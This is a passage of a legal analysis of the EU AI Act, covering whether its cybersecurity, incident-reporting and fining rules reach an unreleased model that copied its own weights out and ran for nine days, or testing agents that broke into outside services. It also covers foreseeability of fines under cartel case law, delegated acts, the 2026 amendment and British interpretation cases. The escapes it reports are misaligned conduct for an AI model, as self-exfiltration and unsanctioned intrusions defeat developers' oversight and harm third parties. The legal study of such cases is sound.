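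Article 55(1)(d) is the clearest match. It requires providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 gives fairly good support for applying this duty here, where the threat was the model itself rather than an outside attacker, since it mentions accidental leakage, unauthorised releases and the circumvention of safety measures alongside theft. Self-exfiltration is easier to bring under the duty than the Hugging Face breach, because in that breach the victim was an outside company and the weights stayed where they were. Losing the weights does not prove a violation, however, because the duty is only to provide adequate protection. An expert would have to say whether the developer's precautions were reasonable for a model of that ability.

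The same event is probably not a serious incident. The copy threatened harm for nine days, but the definition requires that an incident lead to harm, and the legislature deleted the wording that covered incidents that might do so. The event might still meet the definition if one of the online jobs involved a client's personal data and the copy violated data protection law. The AI Office's right to be told that a powerful model was loose in Frankfurt would then depend on whether the copy had been given a job such as tidying a mailing list. That is a poor basis for an early-warning system, but a court could not improve it much without rewriting Article 3(49).

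All of this assumes that Article 55 applied in April. Under the middle position, the article becomes enforceable only if the developer releases the model. The Commission could then ask how the developer had secured the model during testing and what it had learned from the escape. If the developer is alarmed and cancels the release, it never becomes a provider of this model and owes nothing under Article 55 for the nine days, so the more cautious decision carries fewer legal duties. A judge who wanted to avoid this result would need the Commission's full lifecycle reading, and Articles 2(8) and 3(63) are both obstacles to that reading.

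The code of practice deals with the case most directly. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including self-exfiltration of a model's weights, within five days. Signatories also agree to protect unreleased weights against insiders, including models that try to copy themselves out. The developer learned of the copying on the second day, so a signatory would have to report it by the seventh, while the copy was still running. But signing is voluntary, and a court cannot treat a breach of the code as a breach of the Act. The code can serve as evidence that people foresaw self-exfiltration by 2025, but its drafters could not extend the duties that the legislature had adopted a year earlier.

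Even if a case succeeded, the AI Office would be left with tools designed for ordinary products. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers may answer that they have shut one model down and are using another. If the model's weights are on a stranger's server, the developer cannot truthfully say it has shut the model down, and it has no customer to recall the weights from.

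## When a purposive reading leads to a fine: legal certainty and its limits

Besides restricting or recalling a model, the Commission can fine its provider. Unlike a recall, a fine is a punishment, and the law may punish conduct only if it was already prohibited at the time. A court may therefore accept a broad, purposive reading of the AI Act and still have to annul the fine.

### The consultancy that sold no stabilisers

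AC-Treuhand is a Zurich consultancy that runs trade associations and compiles market statistics. In the 1990s it worked for makers of heat stabilisers, which Steptoe's *AC-Treuhand v Commission* describes as products added to PVC to improve its resistance to heat. The makers ran two cartels to fix prices and divide up customers. AC-Treuhand organised and attended their meetings, collected and shared their sales figures, and offered to mediate when they quarrelled. The makers paid it for this work, but it sold no stabilisers. In 2009 the Commission fined it €174,000 for each cartel, for conduct that had ended in 2000.

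The treaty rule, then Article 81(1) EC, prohibits agreements between undertakings and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. AC-Treuhand argued that only firms that give up some of their own freedom to compete can break this rule. In earlier cases, the Court of Justice had described an agreement as a shared intention to behave in a particular way on the market, and AC-Treuhand was not active on the stabiliser market.

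The Court rejected this argument in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015). It first found nothing in the wording that confined the prohibition to firms active on the affected market. Its earlier judgments had also covered agreements that restricted only one party's commercial conduct. The Court then argued from purpose in a single paragraph. The rule exists to keep competition undistorted, and AC-Treuhand's reading could "negate the full effectiveness" of the prohibition, because nobody could stop a firm that actively helped a cartel from outside the market. According to the Commission's statement in WiredGov's *Antitrust* (2015), this was the Court's first ruling on helping a cartel in this way.

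Advocate General Nils Wahl, who had advised the Court to annul the decision, also argued from purpose. According to Lexgo's *Advocate General Wahl issues Opinion on liability of cartel facilitators* (2015), he saw the prohibition as protecting the pressure that competitors put on one another. AC-Treuhand had never put pressure on the stabiliser makers, so it had none to withdraw. Wahl feared that the Commission's reading would expose people who merely give strategic or economic advice to liability, and he thought only the legislature could make accomplices liable. Chillin'Competition's *Two important Opinions* (2015) translates his closing warning, borrowed from the former judge Pierre Pescatore, that effectiveness does not entitle the Court to extend the institutions' powers as far as possible.

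The wording supports the Court's reading, since a firm that attends a cartel's meetings and circulates its figures takes part in the agreement in any ordinary sense. The Court also partly addressed Wahl's concern about advisers by requiring that the firm intended to contribute to the cartel's aims and knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, what the members were doing. The argument from effectiveness is weaker because, as Makis Komninos pointed out in a comment on the Chillin'Competition post, people who help a cartel may still face damages claims and criminal charges under national law.

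### No penalty without law

Article 49(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibit convicting anyone for conduct that was not an offence at the time, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one that applied then. Both articles refer to criminal offences, but the Commission's fines are formally administrative.

A fine can count as criminal even if the law that imposes it says otherwise. In *Engel and Others v the Netherlands* (1976), a case about military discipline, the European Court of Human Rights considered how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence and the severity of the possible penalty. The EU regulation on competition fines states that they are not criminal, but in *Menarini* (2011) the court treated an Italian competition fine of €6 million as criminal, partly because its purpose was to punish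 and deter. Fines under the AI Act must be "dissuasive" and can be far larger, so the guarantee very probably applies to them.

The Court of Justice had already applied it to competition fines in *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission* (2005). The Commission had calculated fines for a cartel in district heating pipes using guidelines issued after the conduct took place. The Court held that judges may clarify the rules on liability case by case. But the guarantee may prevent them from applying a new interpretation to past conduct if the result was not "reasonably foreseeable" at the time of that conduct, especially given the case law then.

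Foreseeability depends on the content of the text, the field it covers, and the number and status of the people it addresses. A law can be foreseeable even if a firm needs a lawyer to work out its consequences. Professionals must take special care. The pipe makers lost because the Commission had always been free to raise fines within the legal maximum.

AC-Treuhand lost on the same test, although no EU court had ruled on a consultancy like it before its conduct ended. The Court held that the firm should have expected the result, "if necessary after taking appropriate legal advice", because the case law had already given "agreement" and "concerted practice" a broad meaning. It said this was confirmed by a 1980 Commission decision that had held a consultancy liable in an Italian glass cartel. Yet the Commission had accepted in 2003 that pursuing such a firm was to some extent new. In the 1990s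 a careful lawyer could have warned AC-Treuhand of a real risk but could hardly have told it that a fine was certain, so the test apparently required only a real risk.

The test is easier to meet when the conduct is plainly wrong. *Dansk Rørindustri* relies on two Strasbourg judgments of 1995, *S.W.* and *C.R. v the United Kingdom*, in which men convicted of raping or trying to rape their wives objected that English law had traditionally exempted husbands. They lost, partly because judges had been narrowing the exemption and partly because the conduct was so obviously wrong. AC-Treuhand did something far less grave, but it knew its clients were fixing prices. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities is doing something regulators want, so it can distinguish its case from AC-Treuhand's.

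### What a provider might have to pay

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is.

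| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |

The actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must be proportionate. If the Commission set the fine for a brief first infringement at a twentieth of the maximum, the largest company in the table would pay €30 million, more than 80 times what AC-Treuhand paid.

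Article 101 gives no method for calculating a fine from these factors. In cartel cases the Commission normally starts from a firm's sales of the product concerned. AC-Treuhand had no such sales, and the Court let the Commission set a lump sum. An unreleased model has no sales either, so the Commission may want to set a lump sum there too. It would have to explain how it reached the figure, because the General Court annulled a fine on the broker ICAP, another firm that had helped cartels, for lack of such an explanation.

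The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In *Schenker* (2013), Austrian freight companies had relied on advice that their cartel was lawful, but the Court held that mistaken legal advice does not protect a firm from a fine. Courts may therefore expect a developer to know what a good lawyer would have warned it about, and a memo saying that Article 2(8) excludes all testing would not protect it.

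### Could a developer have foreseen the reading?

Whether a fine for the 2026 escapes from testing was foreseeable depends on how the Commission brings them under the Act. If it relies on the model already on sale in Europe, the fine was foreseeable from the text of Article 2(8). No court has confirmed the middle position, under which a provider is responsible after release for risks it failed to assess during development. But Article 55 mentions development, so a competent adviser could have warned of this reading, which is probably enough to make the fine foreseeable under *AC-Treuhand*.

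The claim that an unreleased model can fall under the Act if it escapes and affects the EU market was much harder to foresee, because neither the Act's text nor any EU judgment had suggested it. The Commission's virus analogy does not help, since the Strasbourg court held in *Kokkinakis v Greece* (1993) that judges must not extend criminal law by analogy against the accused. American courts have a related rule of lenity, under which they resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

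Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin reported in October, but this does not prove that the outcome was unforeseeable. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager had sold products such as vitamin C without a pharmacist. French courts disagreed about which products counted as medicines, yet the Strasbourg court upheld his conviction because France's highest court had ruled consistently and he could have taken advice. No court has yet developed consistent case law on the AI Act's research exclusions, so a developer has a stronger argument than Cantoni that the outcome was unforeseeable. But the strictest model duties fall on a few companies with large legal departments, and the Court will expect more of them than of a small translation agency that trains its own model.

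Published guidelines make a broad reading easier to foresee. In July 2025 the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models described a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run. Any developer could read this a year before the Hugging Face breach, whereas AC-Treuhand would have had to find a 1980 decision about glass. However, a general statement about lifecycles gives less warning than a decision on similar facts. The Commission also cannot create an offence by publishing its opinion, so a reading that the Act's wording excludes remains *contra legem* even if the guidelines adopt it.

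Guidelines can also protect a company. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will set fines, and may violate the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations if it departs from them. The unnamed official's remark to Euronews about not enforcing in the testing phase gives much weaker protection, because it came three months after the breach and OpenAI cannot have relied on it in July.

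Signing the code of practice shows that a company foresaw certain accidents, but not that it foresaw the Act would punish them. A signatory that had promised to guard against self-exfiltration would struggle to claim that it could not have imagined a leak of its weights, which would help the Commission prove negligence. The company could still argue that the Act did not yet apply to the model, because the code is voluntary and in places requires more than the Act does.

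Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account commitments made in codes of practice when it sets a fine, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower the amount. Lowering it for companies that kept their commitments fits the purpose of the codes better, since few companies would sign if a signature could only count against them.

### Conduct before 2 August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the power to enforce them began a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI already had duties for its released models, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching those duties.

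The Commission could argue that providers had known the amount of the fines and their starting date since 2024. On this view, Article 101 only added a way to enforce existing duties. *Dansk Rørindustri* gives this argument some support, because it requires penalties to match those "fixed" at the time of the infringement, and the legislature had fixed the maximum two years earlier.

The provider has the better argument. The Charter refers to the penalty "applicable" when the offence took place, and in July no fine under Article 101 was applicable. The legislature may have wanted to give the AI Office time to prepare, but providers would have gained little from the delay if the office could later fine them for that year. In a 2012 cartel case, the Court similarly refused to apply the EU's competition rules to the effects a cartel had in a new member state before that state joined, even though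 the proceedings began later. The comparison is imperfect because in that case the prohibition itself did not yet apply.

The Commission therefore probably cannot fine an infringement that was over by the end of July, but it can fine one that continued into August. If a provider's assessment of systemic risk was still inadequate on 2 August, the Commission could fine the provider for the period from that day. A failure to report an incident could also continue until the company files the report, which would matter for RubyGems if that incident was serious enough to require one. The simplest case would be a misleading answer to the Commission's requests for information, because the Commission can fine such answers separately under Article 101 without relying on a disputed reading of the Act's scope.

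The Commission's view that one pre-training run produces one model might work against the Commission. According to PPC Land's timetable, models that were on the market before August 2025 are exempt from enforcement until August 2027. If a newer model came from the same run as one of these, its provider could claim the extra year of exemption.

The procedure for fines is also recent. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 dates from 20 July 2026 and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. This is less of a problem because EU courts normally apply new procedural rules immediately, even to older facts. A provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, which is short for a dispute over whether the Act applies.

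### Does purposive reading make the law less certain?

The usual objection to purposive reading is that people can read a law's words but must guess which purpose a judge will attribute to them. *AC-Treuhand* supports this objection, because the Court and its Advocate General both argued from the purpose of the same provision and reached opposite results. If they could not agree on what the provision was for, a consultancy could hardly have been sure. The AI Act makes the problem worse because its purpose clause combines safety with innovation.

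Defenders of purposive reading reply that literal rules are also uncertain, and easier to evade. If only competitors could be liable for a cartel, they would have a reason to let a consultant organise it. If the AI Act covered only released models, a developer could keep its riskiest experiments in models it never releases. The legislature would then have to add more detailed rules, which would have their own borderline cases. Literal readings can also surprise people. For example, the deepfake definition refers to "existing" events, so a literal reading leaves out an invented flood.

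Courts have long accepted some vagueness in laws that carry fines. A Chillin'Competition post by Alfonso Lamadrid quotes the General Court's ruling in a Microsoft case that "imprecise legal concepts" do not prevent liability. Otherwise the Commission would have to adopt a decision establishing the infringement before it could fine a firm for abusing a dominant position. Lamadrid thought the ruling revealed a lot about competition law, and he meant this partly as criticism.

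The reply is convincing when a company knows that a duty applies and is unsure only how much it requires. A provider that must ensure "adequate" cybersecurity can leave itself a margin by spending more than it thinks necessary. But if it reasonably believes that the Act does not cover its model, it has no reason to write the risk assessment that the Commission later demands. Purposive reading therefore reduces legal certainty more when it extends a law's scope than when it defines what a duty requires. The requirement of intention or negligence reduces the uncertainty a little, much as the knowledge requirement did for cartel consultants.

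### A broad reading with a small fine, or none

In December 2003 the Commission found that AC-Treuhand had helped a different cartel, in organic peroxides, but fined it only €1,000. The small fine let the Commission announce a new policy without heavily punishing the firm for failing to foresee it. The Commission's 2006 guidelines expressly allow a symbolic fine if the decision gives reasons.

The peroxides decision came too late to warn AC-Treuhand about the stabiliser cartels, which had ended three years earlier, but the Commission still fined it €348,000 for them. Wolters Kluwer's *EU's highest court confirms liability of cartel facilitators* raises the possibility that the firm's involvement in many cartels influenced the Commission and the judges.

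On appeal, AC-Treuhand argued that both the prohibition and the level of the fine had to be foreseeable. The Court did not rule on the argument about the fine because the firm had not raised it before the General Court. The first provider to receive a large fine on a new reading of the AI Act could make the same argument, and should do so from the start of its case.

A symbolic fine suits a reading that was foreseeable but untested. If the reading was unforeseeable, Article 49 prohibits any penalty, even one of €1,000. A symbolic fine is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that fines be dissuasive, since it would not deter a company with a turnover of €20 billion. But under Article 101 the Commission "may" impose a fine, with no minimum, and the Court can reduce or cancel one. Either could therefore leave a finding of infringement in place without any payment.

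If the reading was unforeseeable, a court can annul the fine for past conduct and still apply the reading to later conduct. *Dansk Rørindustri* permits this because it limits only the application of a new interpretation to earlier conduct. Outside criminal matters, the Court seldom grants such relief. It normally treats an interpretation as stating what the law has meant since the law took effect. Maciejewski and Theilen complain in *Temporal Aspects of the Interaction between National Law and EU Law* that the Court's recent case law has left legitimate expectations "by the wayside". A company facing a fine can rely on Article 49 instead of asking the Court to make an exception.

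The drawback is that the first developer to cause a new kind of accident pays no fine, and the first accident may be the worst. Under the implementing regulation, however, the Commission may order urgent interim measures on a *prima facie* finding of infringement, including keeping a model off the market. Such an order is meant to prevent harm, so the rule against retroactive penalties is much less of an obstacle. A provider might object that the AI Act authorised the Commission to regulate procedure, not to give itself new powers.

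The Commission can also accept binding commitments from a provider, for example to isolate its test environments better. This could improve safety sooner than a lawsuit over a fine. But a provider that agrees to commitments has little reason to challenge them, so the next developer would still not know whether the Commission's reading of the Act was right.

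## Changing the AI Act without the courts: delegated acts, guidelines and amendment

A developer can sometimes find out whether the AI Act covers its model without waiting for a court ruling. The Commission can adjust some parts of the Act and publish its view of the rest, and Parliament and the Council can amend any of it. If a case does reach court, the judge may ask why nobody used these powers.

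| Means | Who acts | What can change | Time needed | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act under Article 7 | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | High-risk uses within the eight areas of Annex III | Up to six months after adoption | The areas themselves |
| Delegated act under Article 51(3) | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Thresholds and benchmarks for systemic risk | Up to six months after adoption | The definition of systemic risk |
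| Guidelines under Article 96 | Commission | The Commission's published interpretation | No fixed period | The text of the Act |
| Code of practice under Article 56 | Independent experts and providers, with the AI Office | Voluntary commitments | About nine months for the first code | The duties in the Act |
| Review under Article 112 | Commission | Nothing directly, but it can lead to a proposal | Every year for some parts, every four for others | The text of the Act |
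| Amendment | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Any part of the Act | Eight months in 2025–26 | The EU treaties and the Charter |

### Delegated acts

The Commission can use a delegated act to change or supplement a law when the legislature has given it that power. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows this only for "non-essential elements" and reserves the essential ones for legislation.

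The European Commission's *Article 97* page lists all the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts under the AI Act and the procedure for using them. Before adopting an act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three months. An objection from either one stops the act. Either can also revoke the powers at any time. The powers last five years and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

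Under Article 7, the Commission may add a use to the high-risk list in Annex III if the system is intended for one of the list's eight areas, such as employment or education, and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. The Commission could add software that prices motor insurance, if the risk is high enough, because the list already includes life and health insurance. It probably could not add the coding agent that installs security updates on laptops, because none of the eight areas fits it. Adding a new area requires legislation, and the Commission does not have to review the areas until August 2028.

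The Commission may not be able to use this power yet. Article 7 belongs to a part of the Act that the legislature postponed in 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives 2 December 2027 as its starting date for the uses in Annex III. The five years in Article 97 run from August 2024, which suggests that the power was meant to exist earlier. But the legislature could have exempted Article 7 from the postponement, as it did a neighbouring provision on guidelines. For now the delay matters little, since the duties for these systems start on the same day.

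The Commission can already use its power over general-purpose models, because Article 51 has applied since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. If better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the Commission could lower the threshold from 10^25 operations to 10^24. It could not use the same power to cover a model that its developer never releases, because the threshold determines only which models have systemic risk. The exclusion for research before release is in Article 3, which the Commission cannot amend.

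### Could the Commission redefine an AI system?

The definition of an AI system is also in Article 3, and none of the powers in Article 97 extends to that article. The Commission can publish guidelines on how to apply the definition, but only the legislature can change it.

The Commission originally wanted more flexibility. Its 2021 proposal defined AI partly through an annex of techniques, including machine learning and statistical approaches, that the Commission could have updated by delegated act. The legislature dropped the annex and the power to update it, and put a general definition in the Act itself.

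Article 290 would probably prevent the legislature from delegating the whole definition. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court of Justice annulled rules on sea-border patrols that the Council had adopted under a similarly limited power. It held that provisions requiring political choices are essential, and that letting border guards stop ships and detain people was such a choice. The definition of an AI system determines who has duties under the Act, so it is hard to call it non-essential. A list of techniques might have been easier to defend as non-essential.

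The legislature's treatment of a lesser definition, "safety component", supports the same point. The term helps decide which AI in machines and other products is high-risk. By 2026 the European Union had concluded that the definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk, so it narrowed the definition in the amending regulation.

### The 2026 amendment

The Commission proposed that regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 in its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026). The Council followed on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

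Eight months is fast for the EU, which took more than three years to pass the original Act and nearly eight years to replace its gene-editing rules after the 2018 judgment. But the legislature had an unusual deadline, because without the amendment the rules for the uses in Annex III would have begun to apply six days later, before the technical standards were ready.

Much of the regulation postpones or lightens duties. It delayed the Annex III rules by 16 months and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. It also gave member states another year to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop AI under an authority's supervision. Employers must now support their staff's AI literacy, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

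The regulation also strengthened enforcement. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it can inspect premises and impose fines. The legislature added a requirement that the office have adequate resources. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July.

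The main new prohibition covers "nudification" apps, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. It has applied since 2 December 2026 and is the clearest example so far of the EU choosing amendment over interpretation. The Act already prohibited AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, and a judge concerned with human dignity might have tried to extend those bans. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concluded that they did not cover these systems, which do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour.

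The legislature then wrote distinctions that no court could have derived from the old text. A provider breaks the new rule if it intended its system to make such images, or if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system to make such images. The ban on nudification exempts cartoons and, under certain conditions, medical uses.

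### What the review missed

The same Commission report was the first annual review under Article 112. The Commission had received 547 responses to a public consultation and examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. About half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. The incident data ended in May 2025, a year before the Commission published the report. By the time of publication, Parliament and the Council had already agreed on the nudification ban.

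The review does not discuss agents. One member state had suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk well enough and decided only to monitor it. Such a ban would probably not have covered the 2026 escapes, because nobody had intended the agents to attack outsiders.

Later reviews may be better informed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the AI Office presented the Act's Advisory Forum with a survey of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The European Commission's *Article 112* page lists a review of the AI Office's powers due by August 2028 and a review of the whole Act due by August 2029. The Commission must propose amendments if necessary, taking account of "developments in technology", but it decides whether they are necessary.

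So far the Commission does not seem to think an amendment is needed. Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). This is partly a legal position, because if the Commission proposed an amendment to cover escapes from testing, OpenAI and Anthropic could cite the proposal as evidence that the present Act does not cover such escapes.

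### Two inferences from silence

The regulation did not mention internal deployment or escapes from testing, and it mentioned agents once. A developer could argue that this leaves judges no gap to fill. The legislature knew that AI would change and decided who may update which part of the Act and under what conditions. A court that added a high-risk use by interpretation would bypass the expert consultation and the veto of Parliament and the Council. The legislature also amended Article 2, on the Act's scope, and extended the rules on real-world testing to more products, but did not change the exclusion for testing before release. It addressed new technology expressly when it wanted to, as with nudification.

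The European Commission could infer the opposite, that the legislature provided for annual reviews and adjustable thresholds because it wanted the Act to keep pace with technology. In its review, the Commission calls the Act "flexible and future-proof". Under Recital 12, the definition of an AI system should provide "flexibility to accommodate the rapid technological developments in this field". Since no delegated act can change the definition, that flexibility has to come mostly from interpretation.

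The developer's argument is stronger for closed lists and numerical thresholds, which the Act already has a procedure for updating. The Commission's is stronger for general terms such as "AI system" or "effectively" overseen, which the legislature left for authorities and courts to apply. "Placing on the market" is harder to classify because it is a general term that also fixes the Act's scope, which the legislature did not let the Commission change. This is a reason for courts to be cautious, but it does not bar them from interpreting the term, since they regularly interpret essential provisions.

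How much a court can infer from the legislature's silence also depends on what the legislature knew in June 2026. It had heard about agents, since a member of Parliament had asked the Commission about them nine months earlier. Its only reference to them is in a new Annex XIV, which lists types of AI system so that conformity assessment bodies can state which ones they are competent to check. The last entry covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". The entry creates no duties, but it would make little sense if agents were not AI systems, so it should settle most of the remaining doubt about whether the definition covers them.

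The legislature could also have known about the dispute over internal deployment, because the Commission had published its view in July 2025 that some internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market. The legislature neither corrected nor confirmed this view, and each side can present that silence as approval of its own reading. Neither argument is strong, because the amending regulation's stated purpose is to make "targeted amendments" that solve implementation problems.

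The legislature's silence on escapes from testing means little so far, because the votes came before the disclosures. It will mean more if the legislature amends the Act again and still leaves the exclusion unchanged.

In the e-book case, the legislature had re-enacted the lending rules without mentioning e-books, but the Court did not treat such silence as decisive. Unlike the lending directive, the AI Act has its own procedures for updates, so a developer can argue that the e-book case does not apply where one of those procedures would have been enough.

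### Guidelines and codes in court

Guidelines take less time than any of these changes, and neither Parliament nor the Council can veto them. The Commission has used them to address some of the most disputed questions, including when a model's lifecycle begins and whether a vendor's silence makes an agent high-risk. The Court of Justice can disagree with them.

National judges have a little less freedom. In *Grimaldi* (1989), a migrant worker in Belgium sought compensation for a disease not on the Belgian list of occupational diseases, and relied on two Commission recommendations. The Court held that recommendations create no enforceable rights, but national courts must take them into consideration, especially when they clarify binding rules. Guidelines under the AI Act probably deserve at least as much attention, because the Act provides for them and requires member states to take them into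 account when enforcing it.

Guidelines limit the Commission's own discretion, as in *Dansk Rørindustri*, but do not bind national authorities. In *Expedia* (2012), the Court held that a Commission notice on minor restrictions of competition did not bind the French competition authority. An employer that follows the Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI could therefore face a national authority that reads the Act more strictly, although the guidelines would help the employer argue that a fine was unforeseeable. A national court can also ask the Court whether guidelines are valid. The Court accepted such a question about non-binding European Banking Authority guidelines in *FBF* (2021).

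The code of practice has less authority. Under the original Act, the Commission could have approved a code by implementing act and given it general validity throughout the EU. The legislature removed this power in 2026, reasoning that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company complies with the Act. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but a court could find that a company broke the Act even though it kept its commitments under the code.

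Lawyers have nevertheless begun to interpret the code as if it were legislation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, examines Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The code distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the management works. The report considers the commitment's literal meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose, as well as proportionality and effectiveness. It then compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist for companies.

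Reading the code by its purpose can help when, for example, a company makes one manager responsible both for a risk and for assuring the board that the risk is under control. The company might say that it has allocated both responsibilities, as the code requires. A purposive reader would answer that assurance is worth little when people check their own work.

But independent experts wrote the code, not a legislature. If the AI Office used the principle of effectiveness to read much more into the code than its wording contains, it would hold signatories to promises they had not made, and some might withdraw. A court deciding whether a provider had adequately mitigated systemic risk under Article 55 could treat the October report as evidence of good practice, but it would have no reason to treat the report's reading of the code as an interpretation of the Act.

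## Cloned embryos and AI inventors: the British and Australian courts

Courts in Britain and Australia also read a statute's words in light of their context and purpose. Two long disputes tested the limits of this approach. In the first, the House of Lords, Britain's highest court until 2009, applied a 1990 Act on human embryos to cloned embryos, although the Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. In the second, an American computer scientist sought patents for inventions he attributed to an AI system. Courts in both countries refused them, even though Australia's Patents Act has a purpose clause about promoting innovation.

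### Lord Wilberforce's test

The British counterpart to dynamic interpretation in EU law is the doctrine that a statute is "always speaking". The phrase goes back to George Coode, a barrister who in 1845 advised drafters to write rules in the present tense, because readers would naturally apply them to events at any time while they were in force. Lawyers later gave the phrase a much wider meaning. As Lords Hamblen and Burrows explained in *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty’s Revenue* (2023), courts should generally interpret a statute in light of later changes in technology, science, social attitudes and the law itself, even if nobody could have foreseen them. The exception is a provision whose wording, context and purpose clearly tie it to the past.

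In the 1990s, for example, the House of Lords held that "bodily harm" in an 1861 Act includes psychiatric illness, which Victorian legislators would not have had in mind. The doctrine lets judges take account of the present, but it does not settle which new things a particular statute covers. Courts decide that using a test from a dissenting judgment.

The Abortion Act 1967 made it lawful for "a registered medical practitioner" to terminate a pregnancy. Hospitals later adopted a method in which a nurse pumped fluid into the womb while a doctor was on call but not necessarily in the room. In *Royal College of Nursing of the United Kingdom v Department of Health* (1981), the House of Lords held by three votes to two that this was lawful. The majority took "termination" to mean the whole treatment, and the doctor remained in charge of that. If the word meant only the miscarriage, everyone involved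 would commit a crime whenever the treatment failed, as it did in one or two per cent of cases.

Lord Wilberforce disagreed with the result, but later judges adopted his method. A judge begins with the state of affairs that Parliament knew about. The statute may cover a new state of affairs if it belongs to "the same genus of facts", or if extending the statute is the only way to fulfil its clear purpose. Judges should hesitate more if Parliament meant the law to be restrictive, and much more if the new subject is "different in kind or dimension". In Lord Wilberforce's words, judges "cannot fill gaps", so they must never ask what Parliament would have done about the new facts and then supply the answer themselves.

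The test leaves a judge free to decide how broadly to describe the genus. Lord Wilberforce and the majority disagreed about little except whether Parliament in 1967 had legislated for treatment that doctors carry out, which would put the nurses outside the Act, or treatment that doctors direct, which would put them within it.

### An embryo without fertilisation

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 requires anyone who creates or uses a human embryo outside the body to have a licence from a public authority. The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Scientists in Scotland then cloned Dolly the sheep by cell nuclear replacement, which means removing the nucleus of an unfertilised egg and inserting one from a body cell. The same method could in principle produce a human embryo.

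Bruno Quintavalle sued on behalf of the ProLife Alliance, which opposed cloning. He argued that a cloned embryo was not an embryo under the Act, so the authority had no power to license research on it. Morgan and Ford point out in *Cell phoney* that, on that view, nobody regulated such research and Parliament might need to legislate. The Alliance presumably hoped that Parliament would ban it.

On 15 November 2001, Mr Justice Crane agreed with Quintavalle in the High Court, holding in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* that the Act required fertilisation, which a cloned cell had not undergone. Within three weeks, Parliament passed an emergency law, the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. This prevented the birth of a cloned child, but on the High Court's reading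 scientists could still make cloned embryos in a laboratory without a licence.

The Court of Appeal closed that gap in January 2002, two days after the hearing began, according to ICLR's *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*. The House of Lords upheld its decision in March 2003.

Lord Bingham described the court's task in *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle* as giving effect to Parliament's purpose "within the permissible bounds of interpretation". The difficulty was the phrase "where fertilisation is complete". He read it as setting the point from which the Act treats an embryo as an embryo. Parliament had needed to choose that point, and had assumed that embryos were created by fertilisation because it knew of no other way. The core of the definition was "a live human embryo", which includes a cloned embryo.

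On this reading, the awkward phrase still has a function, because it marks the starting point for every embryo that fertilisation produces. By contrast, a broad reading of the AI Act's deepfake definition makes the word "existing" redundant.

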